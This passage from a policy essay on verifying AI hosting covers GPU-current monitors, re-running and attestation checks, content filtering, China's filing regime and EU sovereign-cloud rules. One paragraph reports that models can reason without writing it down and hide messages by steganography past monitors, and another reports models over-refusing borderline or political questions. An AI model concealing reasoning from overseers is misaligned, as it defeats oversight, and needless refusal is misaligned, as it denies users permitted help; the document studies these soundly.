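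Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating because it is trained only on permitted work and flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model, and hid short episodes of training inside ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes it was scored on, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but the same rate across a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

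Kimpson's monitor also depends on a recording of the permitted work, and if the operator tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. An inspector can run a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts, but this does not expose every kind of tampering. A state host could make the recording itself. An inspector would need control of the machines while making it and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, would probably also need to monitor the site continuously, both of which resident inspectors could do.

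### The model: running the answer again

A host may say that it is serving an approved model while serving a cheaper or altered one, or it may serve the right model incorrectly by mistake. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went undetected for weeks and made its models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions.

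The obvious check is to give the same request to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. But the same model can give different answers to the same request, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order changes with the chip, the software and the number of other requests in progress. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model with no deliberate randomness gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times.

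Karvonen and colleagues get round this by sharing the random numbers. A model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It scores each candidate token, the software adds random noise to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. If the checker uses the same noise as the host, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the checker measures the gap between the totals for its own token and the host's. The gap is small if the cause is harmless rounding and large if the host ran a different model.

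Tests of the method covered three open-weight models, with about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Five set-ups ran the model honestly on different chips and software, and four contained a deliberate error. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method identified a heavily compressed copy of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, a slight increase in randomness remained hard to detect when the honest hosts used a mixture of chips. The method therefore works best when the checker has the same hardware as the host.

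*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an exact match is often possible. Identical conditions gave results identical to the last bit, except in a few models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The host has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divides the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips process together at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. For the parts of a small model, it exactly reproduced the results of several generations of NVIDIA chips. The program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, in which only part of the model works on each token, but Cankaya expects it to extend to that design.

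Checking a model's answers by re-running them requires the weights, so only the developer, the host or somebody they trust can check a closed model, while anyone can check an open-weight one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a partial solution in which the provider records intermediate results and a customer recomputes selected parts of the model inside protected hardware. A hosting mandate would give the state a working copy of the weights, but a law could instead require developers to deposit a copy with a public checking laboratory.

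### How many answers to check

Suppose 1 per cent of a host's answers come from an unapproved model. The probability that a random answer comes from the approved one is 0.99, so the probability that n random answers all do is 0.99ⁿ. Checking n answers therefore finds at least one unapproved answer with probability

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a host's answers are unapproved, a random sample of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 95 per cent with a sample of 300 and 99 per cent with 459. These figures are the same whether the host answers a million requests a day or a billion. If only 0.1 per cent of the answers were unapproved, the checker would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

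Cankaya estimates the work of checking 3,200 requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Even with slow software imitation, this seems to need only about 30 server processors, which would be roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation at a service that handles two trillion tokens a day. A state that wanted to know which models were running could buy a small checking laboratory and leave the serving to private data centres.

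The calculation assumes that the sample is random, so the host must not know in advance which answers the inspector will pick. The log must also be complete, since a host that leaves out the unapproved answers will pass every time. A host that rarely misbehaves is also unlikely to be caught. If one answer in a million came from an unapproved model, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including one.

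It also assumes that the check is always right. If the check recognised only half of the unapproved answers, the chance of catching the host with 300 samples would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of approved answers, an honest host also has a 95 per cent chance of at least one flag in 300 samples. The inspector would expect three flags from an honest host and about six from a dishonest one, which is too small a difference to justify a fine or a shutdown. Each flagged answer would need a stricter second test, for which Cankaya's exact matching would be valuable.

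The checking machine also has to be trustworthy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends simple code, protected hardware and independence from the serving machines, so that an attacker would have to break into both. Several teams could each run their own checker. A state host that checked its own answers would lose much of this independence, as a technology company does when it audits itself.

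### Attestation and its price

Attestation can show which model is running without regenerating any answers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips.

1. The processor starts a sealed virtual machine, whose memory the host's own software cannot read, and signs a measurement of what it loaded.
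2. The AI chips start in confidential mode and produce a signed report of their own.
3. The remote party traces both signatures back to the manufacturers.
4. Once this check succeeds, the chips release the keys for the session. The hardware then encrypts data on its way between the processor and the chips, and from one chip to another.

A regulator could use attestation to check that the model the public uses is the one that passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the test program, the test questions and the weights into a sealed machine, which publishes the score and a hash of each input. If the service later attests to the same weights hash, it is running the model that passed. A country that tests models before launch, as China does, could in principle check every data centre this way. Attestation cannot show that the test was good, though, and Scher and Thiergart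 warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure already offers a confidential inference service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. But *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that none of the four vendors it examined offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through its ordinary model interface. The paper suggests that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting their existing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, rates attestation on AI chips as needing further research before regulators can depend on it.

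A state host is the hardest case for attestation. Sealed machines protect users from whoever runs them, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and a state host would have physical access to the chips. Every signature also traces back to Intel or NVIDIA, so a government outside the United States would have to trust two American companies. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of chip-based verification.

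Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model down vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid, whose company works on confidential AI, measured it on the newer B200.

| Measurement | Workload | Loss of throughput |
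|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Inference on H100 | 4–8%, less with large batches and long inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on one H100, two models | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Inference on B200 | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Inference on B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses than the table, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the gap by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as is usual. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication, which the hardware has to encrypt, while the chips' own calculations ran at almost full speed. Standard software sends the chips many small commands, each with its own encryption delay, so bundling them removes most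 of the loss. Attestation itself seems to add no further delay during use, as *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200.

If a national service needed 100,000 chips for ordinary inference, a loss of 3 per cent would mean buying about 3,000 more, and a loss of 15 per cent about 18,000 more. A state host would need either engineers who could tune the software or a budget for the extra chips.

### The content: requests, answers and reasoning

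The most direct form of monitoring is reading users' prompts and the model's replies. An inspector with a right to a private host's logs could read the same text as a state host, though usually later and after requesting it. This difference matters most when a dangerous request is in progress, because a state host could stop it without contacting anyone. A private host can also stop it, and a law could require it to do so.

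Dangerous requests are hard to find even when the host can read every request. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one harmless request in a thousand. For every million requests, the filter would flag nine or ten dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so someone would have to read about a hundred messages to find each real threat. A country that sent a billion requests a day would produce about a million flags a day, and the state would have to employ people to read them or let a second model decide.

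Some analysis does not require people to read individual messages. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see descriptions of the groups. A state could publish such descriptions, which would show, for instance, that many people had started asking for help with a new kind of fraud. The method is weaker for rare dangers, such as one person designing a weapon, because a group has to be large enough to keep its members anonymous. The chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used protect privacy better still, but they reveal only the kind of work a chip is doing.

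Confidential computing forces a choice between privacy and monitoring, because a host that cannot read requests cannot filter them in the ordinary way. Asad and Grunseid note that the host also loses detailed performance profiling, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode because the profiler could leak protected data. Power consumption hardly changes, so the host could probably still use a meter outside the chip to distinguish training from inference, but not to learn what users were asking.

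One way to reduce the conflict is to put the filter inside the sealed machine with the model, where it would read every request and send out only alerts. Attestation would prove to users that only this filter was reading their messages. If officials widened it to look for political speech, its hash would change, and anyone who compared the hash with a published list, like the one for Azure's service, would notice. Users would still need somebody they trusted to read the filter's code and explain what it did.

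Without the text of the message, an alert is almost useless to an investigator and the user can't contest it, but including the text reveals what that user wrote. With the hypothetical filter above, about 1,000 harmless messages in every million would reach officials. This may be the best available compromise, but the law would have to specify who reads the messages and how soon they delete them. The design works equally well with a private host, whose staff could read the alerts first and pass on only the serious ones.

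Even a host that reads everything may not understand what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has been one of the best ways to notice a model planning to cheat or deceive. But a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning leaves no such text. Answers can also mislead, because innocent-looking data can hide a message. Cankaya warns that this technique, called steganography, can survive even when somebody monitors all the traffic. Re-running the model exactly can expose a host that tampers with answers in this way, but it cannot explain why an unaltered model answered as it did.

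These limits apply to both state and private hosts, since reasoning that a model does not write down does not appear in any host's logs. Having the weights helps little, because nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behaviour by examining them. A government could refuse to host models that do not write out their reasoning, or forbid private hosts from serving them, but a model might satisfy such a rule and still leave out important reasoning.

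## China's filing system and its shared government computing

China has not adopted a hosting mandate, although its government has strong powers over technology companies. Chinese companies serve AI models to the public from machines they run or rent. They must put these services on record with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, a procedure called filing. Within government, the state asks lower levels to share the computers and models of the levels above them.

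### The rules behind filing

China's filing system began with recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which videos, news stories or products a user sees. The rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. They require providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules do not define these phrases, but they seem to cover any service that could shape what many people think or bring them together.

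The provider has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm, and the information it intends to publish. The national or provincial regulator then has 30 working days to confirm that the documents are complete, issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must display the number on its website or app and report changes within ten working days. If it files false information, the regulator can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The first public list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

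At this stage filing worked as a register, since a company could launch first and file afterwards. Separate rules soon extended it to AI-generated images, video and voices (*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, 2026). In August 2023 the Interim Measures on generative AI extended it again, to chatbots and other systems built on large language models. The English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. Organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A Chinese insurer that used a claims assistant internally would probably not have to file, but it might if it opened the same assistant to its policyholders.

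The Interim Measures also impose duties after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must restrict or suspend the account, keep the records and report the violation. Officials can inspect a provider and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. When a service based abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it by technical means. China uses this power to deal with the foreign hosts that would undermine a hosting mandate.

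### What happens when a company files a model

Under the Interim Measures, generative AI formally goes through the 2022 procedure, but the regulator built a second, much stricter procedure alongside it, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its author, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process.

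1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own model and submits a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates accounts through which the provincial regulator can question the model before release. Some of the lawyers said that the regulator hires outside agencies to do this.
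4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. When they are satisfied, the service receives its number and appears on the public list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the papers to Beijing. The procedure was also changing from month to month, so the details may be different now. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that has published a guide to the process, describes a provincial review followed by a national one, and puts the total at three to six months in its comparison of the different routes.

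Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Sheehan's reading fits the lawyers' accounts better. The regulator publishes no refusals, and one lawyer explained that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. Some companies may keep revising and resubmitting for a long time.

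The tests now follow a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collecting the data. At least 90 per cent of the answers the company samples from the model must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal material, and must answer all others.

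A 90 per cent pass mark can catch a model that often gives bad answers, but it is a poor test for rare and serious dangers. Tech Jacks Solutions says the test bank has at least 2,000 questions. A model that answered one question in a thousand badly would give about two bad answers on 2,000 questions and score 99.9 per cent, even if both answers were instructions for making a weapon. The officials who question the model separately might notice, but nobody outside knows what they ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on forbidden content.

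The companies also do much of the testing themselves. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, this was true under an earlier version of the requirements, when developers filtered their own training data and monitored both questions and answers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

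### Models and the applications built on them

A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model does not need to file. It instead registers the application with the local internet regulator, a quicker process that requires fewer documents. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles filing, although companies apply through their local office. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), defines registration as the route for applications that directly call a filed model, through a programming interface or other means.

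Whether a business must file or only register depends partly on who hosts the model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the Chinese market, a business must file if it developed the model, fine-tuned it or deployed it independently. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would therefore have to file, while one that offered the same model by sending its customers' questions to a host that had already filed would only have to register. Chinese regulators thus impose heavier duties on hosting but do not take it over.

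The regulator publishes new totals every two months. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for February from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and those for June from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The April totals are the February totals plus the 72 services and 49 applications that Digital Policy Alert reports for March and April. The October totals come from the regulator's November notice, and the August totals are the October totals minus the September and October additions.

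| Total up to | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registered applications more than doubled in ten months, while filed services grew by two-thirds, but neither figure measures how carefully officials reviewed them. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering using the full procedure only for high-risk models. It accepted 446 services in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The regulator may have hired more testers or made the tests lighter, and the totals are consistent with both. They also leave out rejected and abandoned applications. The work is unevenly spread, with Beijing alone accounting for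 325 filed services by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

Some of the newest entries run on the user's own phone, so a hosting mandate could not cover them. The phone's owner is the host, and no data centre can log the questions or switch the model off. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that the regulator accepted seven such services in July and August 2026. The regulator added three more in September and October. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung among the first seven providers.

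### What the regulator can see

Filing tells the state which company is responsible for a service and requires a test before launch. The state can threaten to take a service off the market if it is unfiled or breaks the rules, and officials can demand records and explanations later. The company or its cloud provider keeps the weights, logs and access keys, so the state has about as much control as it would under testing before release, though filing adds some of the duties of supervised private hosting.

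The regulator has no live view of the running model. It learns about a dangerous request only if the provider notices and reports it, a user complains, or officials look for it. A company could also display a valid filing number while serving a different version of the model, and the published rules do not require the re-running or attestation that would expose this.

Updates are the clearest example. The 2022 rules require providers to report changes, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that the registries list model families and generally don't show new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models fall under a single entry. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers*, DeepSeek has only two registrations, and the first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release that made the company famous. The regulator's November notice lists 133 new filings over two months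 but only one change to a filed service, and Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in that time. A state host would see every new version, but a law could also require private hosts to report the hash of the weights they serve.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares several countries' rules and concludes that China's cover a model's output most completely, partly because AI-generated material must carry labels. It finds that China's rules do not cover agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and that individuals with a grievance have little recourse.

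### Enforcement

In April 2026 the regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included failure to file or register, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also removed more than six million pieces of content and taken down nine open-source datasets. The product total combines all these violations, so it doesn't show how many services had simply not filed.

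Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that a second phase dealt with about 2,400 websites and apps by early September and acted against some 49,000 accounts. Providers that refused to correct problems faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. The second phase concentrated on other problems, such as fake disaster footage, impersonation and harm to children, so the drop from 14,000 products to 2,400 does not mean that compliance improved.

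Private companies and local officials did most of the work. Beijing's regulator combined companies' own checks with patrols, technical screening and tips from the public. Huawei added a filing check to its app store review, so a service without a filing number can lose its customers even if nobody shuts down its servers. The AI company MiniMax reported blocking people who tried to use its models to write viruses and phishing software. Supporters of a mandate want a state host to do this kind of monitoring, but here a private company did it under state pressure.

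Judging from the published cases, the campaign had little to do with the dangers people fear from frontier models. The second phase's examples include accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels, swap celebrities' faces or spread false news. Its only category for AI products and apps consists of agents whose descriptions and conversations contained pornography or material harmful to children. Officials therefore did act against agents, which qualifies the finding in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but they treated the agents as publishers of text and gave no example of one that took a harmful action on its own.

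### Political content

The filing system also enforces political limits. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbid material that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. To pass review, a company has to build these limits into its training data, keyword lists and refusals.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China looked for the filing system's effects in Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 (HRIC 2026). The model avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject, but it gave a direct and detailed reply when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. HRIC reports only a handful of questions, but a general reluctance to discuss politicians would not easily explain the difference.

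Filing is probably not the only cause of this reluctance. HRIC also describes a study in which Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those involving more permissive ones. Foreign models don't have to pass a Chinese test unless their makers want to sell them in China, so some of the reluctance may come from training text or from caution about foreign law. Chinese companies also face laws and pressures besides filing.

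Strict content rules seem to encourage models to refuse too much. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested a range of models on 2,303 questions and found that the high compliance scores came from refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. The national standard forbids such refusals, since it requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or a trap. But a company has reason to ignore this requirement if it expects officials to object more to a forbidden answer than to an unnecessary refusal.

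Private hosting has not protected Chinese users from censorship, because a state with enough power over companies can have them do the filtering. But under a hosting mandate, the state could change a filter without a company's help, and fewer people outside the government would know about the change.

### Shared computing for government offices

In October 2025 the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued guidelines on how government bodies should use large AI models. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026) is a full translation. The suggested uses include answering the public's questions, drafting documents, predicting disasters, analysing surveillance footage and helping officers enforce the law.

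The guidelines call for centralized deployment. Provinces, and central departments with the means, may install computing power and models and offer them to lower offices over the government's unclassified network. Prefectures, the level below provinces, follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the same computing power and models as the government above them, and should not build their own. Each province is to create one platform and keep a single ledger of its AI chips, models and datasets. The platform monitors the models and allocates computing power to offices that apply for it.

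The guidelines refer to two larger national projects. One builds data centres in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. The other, the National Integrated Compute Network, is meant to link computing power across the country. Under the guidelines, local governments should plan their AI data centres around both. The guidelines do not specify how much of the network's capacity would go to government AI.

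The stated reasons are mostly about waste. The guidelines warn against duplicate construction, "model silos" that offices cannot share, and new systems that officials install for show and nobody uses. Security is another reason, because the planners expect scattered systems to be harder to protect. That is sensible, since a county office is unlikely to employ anybody who can recognise an attack on a language model, while a province might. But centralising makes every office in a province depend on one platform, and the guidelines address that risk only with a general demand for emergency plans.

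The state has oversight of its own services that filing does not provide. Departments must test a model before launch, monitor its accuracy, response times and security in real time, keep logs and audit them regularly. However, the departments that run the systems do this auditing themselves, and the guidelines mention no outside body to check them. A province's platform could hold the public's questions alongside law enforcement tools, so other rules would have to determine who may read the logs.

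The guidelines encourage having companies build and operate the systems, with the government paying according to use, so central deployment does not require civil servants to run the machines. A province could therefore follow the guidelines by renting a well-supervised private service. For general tasks such as drafting, the guidelines say departments should use only commercial models that have completed filing, which links the filing system to shared government computing. Departments should also use computing power and models available over the internet, provided that no secrets leak. CSET notes that the guidelines recommend no particular models or providers and do not explain how governments should choose them.

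The idea of moving official computing onto state-controlled machines predates today's chatbots. In 2021 the city of Tianjin ordered state firms to move to a state-owned cloud. The order goes further than the 2025 guidelines because it covers businesses as well as government offices and specifies who must own the cloud. But it is an owner's instruction to its own companies and places no duty on private firms or their customers. It governs where state firms keep their data and software, which is very different from governing where the public may use an AI model.

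### Why the Chinese case does not settle the question

China has chosen to register commercial AI services and to centralise hosting only for its own agencies. This weakens the claim that a state must run the machines to control what the public sees. It is weaker evidence about countries with less power over companies. Chinese officials can summon a company's managers, have its app removed from every major store and block its foreign rivals, so filing carries a threat that it would not carry elsewhere. A government without those powers might need stronger legal authority over private hosts, or might have more reason to want its own machines.

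The choice also does not show that filing makes AI safer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, with preventing catastrophes a lesser aim, although it says they set useful precedents. Success at keeping forbidden topics out of chatbots does not show whether the system would detect someone designing a pathogen. The regulator reports how many services it accepted and how much it removed, but to judge safety, researchers would need to know how often models caused serious harm before and after filing began, or how filed services compare with similar unfiled ones. The before-and-after comparison is limited because companies released most of the models in question after the rules took effect.

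There is even less evidence on central government hosting. The 2025 guidelines are a plan that officials describe as a reference they will adjust. They also combine shared machines with testing, log audits and human review, all of which a private host could provide. If government chatbots made fewer mistakes after a province centralised them, the improvement might come from the human review. A fairer test would compare two provinces that used the same filed model under the same national rules, one on a shared platform and the other through separate county contracts. It would count each province's leaks and outages, and the hours each took to withdraw a faulty version.

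## Sovereign cloud rules and the computing power states run

Outside China, sovereign cloud rules come closest to restricting where an AI model may run. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service, usually run by a private company, that is built to keep data and operations under one state's law. Governments write these rules because they worry about who controls the machines, the same concern that motivates a hosting mandate. But they mostly fear control by a foreign government, and most have responded by certifying private hosts.

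### The American law behind many of the rules

In December 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails Microsoft kept in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

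Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. The Act also gives providers a specific right to object when complying would break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States about such requests. A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets American intelligence agencies compel providers to help them collect foreigners' communications.

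Keeping data inside a country protects it much less than people tend to assume. If a French ministry sends a question to a model on Microsoft's machines in Paris, the data stays in France but an American company controls it. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, counts foreign laws that could reach such data among the threats to cloud hosting. In a written question, a deputy in France's National Assembly complained that Amazon's new European cloud remains subject to two American laws, the CLOUD Act and FISA, and objected to Germany's cybersecurity agency endorsing it. Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

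Encryption can protect stored files from CLOUD Act demands because the Act does not oblige a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores. A customer who keeps the only key can leave the provider with nothing useful to hand over. But an AI model needs its input in unencrypted form, so the host has to decrypt each question, at least inside a sealed machine. A rule about who keeps the keys therefore protects an AI service less than it protects an archive.

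### France's certificate

In France, ANSSI certifies cloud services under SecNumCloud. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires a provider to store and process its customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there, although support staff may work elsewhere under European supervision. The location rule also covers technical data such as logs, access settings and the identities of administrators, which could be valuable to a foreign agency even without the customers' data.

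The ownership rules are stricter. The provider must have its head office and main establishment in an EU country. No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of its capital or votes, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39 per cent. None of them may have a veto or choose most of the board. The provider may buy technology from a foreign company, as long as that company has no technical means of obtaining the data. The provider must be able to keep the service going without that company, using its own skills or help available from at least two other companies. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud technology under these rules, and ANSSI certified it in December 2025.

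An approved outside auditor must examine a certified service every year, under a three-year programme that includes attempts to break into it and checks on the code of its security functions. Customers' contracts must also allow ANSSI to carry out its own audits. After a complaint, ANSSI can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and a provider that loses it must let its customers leave without penalty. A certified provider may also sell uncertified services, so customers have to ask for the certified one.

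Providers can choose whether to obtain the certificate, and private companies, such as the insurer in the earlier example, can use any host they like. Public bodies have less choice. ANSSI explains that under a government policy called "cloud au centre" (cloud at the centre), administrations must use SecNumCloud services to host data that the state classes as sensitive. The SREN law, a May 2024 law on digital regulation, put part of this policy into statute. It requires state administrations and certain public operators to protect particularly sensitive data against access by foreign authorities when a private cloud company hosts it.

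### The EU's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal dated 3 June, would create a common EU-wide framework. According to the proposal, three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. The share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries about foreign access to data and that a foreign government's decision could cut off a service Europeans depend on.

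The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", and public bodies could normally buy only services that meet one of them. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria, and the table compares them with France's.

| | Where data must stay | Foreign ownership of the host | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud | In the EU | At most 24% for one non-EU company and 39% for all of them | Administer the service from the EU | Allowed if the supplier cannot reach the data and the host can manage without it |
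| EU level 1 | In the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | Allowed, with a condition about the owner's home country | Outside support allowed, with safeguards | No general limit |
| EU level 2 | As level 1 | Allowed if the owner cannot reach the data or interrupt the service | Located in the EU, and EU citizens if the customer asks | Allowed, with audits of security-relevant code and a plan for replacing it |
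| EU level 3 | As level 1 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens | As level 2 |
| EU level 4 | In the EU for all sensitive data | Not allowed | EU citizens | Allowed only if no foreign entity controls its development |

At level 1, the owner's home country must not require companies to report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This seems to be aimed at China, which has required such reports since 2021. From level 2 upwards, a European company must also keep any foreign subsidiary legally and technically separate from the parent. That is sensible, because a French host with an American branch might otherwise itself receive a CLOUD Act order.

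A provider can declare its own compliance with level 1, but for the higher levels it must pay an independent auditor, who reviews the service again each year. The national authority then has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other EU countries have another 60 days to object. The auditor checks that cryptographic material, such as encryption keys, is in the EU. But no level requires the customer to hold the only copy of a key, so the host could still decrypt the data.

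Each government would have a year to identify the public activities that matter to public order, in areas such as defence, justice and energy, and to assign each a level from 2 to 4. Other public bodies would need only level 1. An office that had to change its cloud provider would have at most 12 months to move. An office could buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one existed or if the cost would be disproportionate. It could probably use the first exception to get a frontier model that only an American host offered.

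In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) argue that the framework would mostly preserve the status quo. About 70 per cent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without an assessment of whether they need a higher level. Level 2 would still admit "sovereign" services that involve the big American companies. The criteria do not cover hardware, which matters for AI because a European host at level 4 would probably still run its models on NVIDIA chips.

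The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary explains that Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November and noted that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. A week earlier, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that Parliament had presented a report on reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI.

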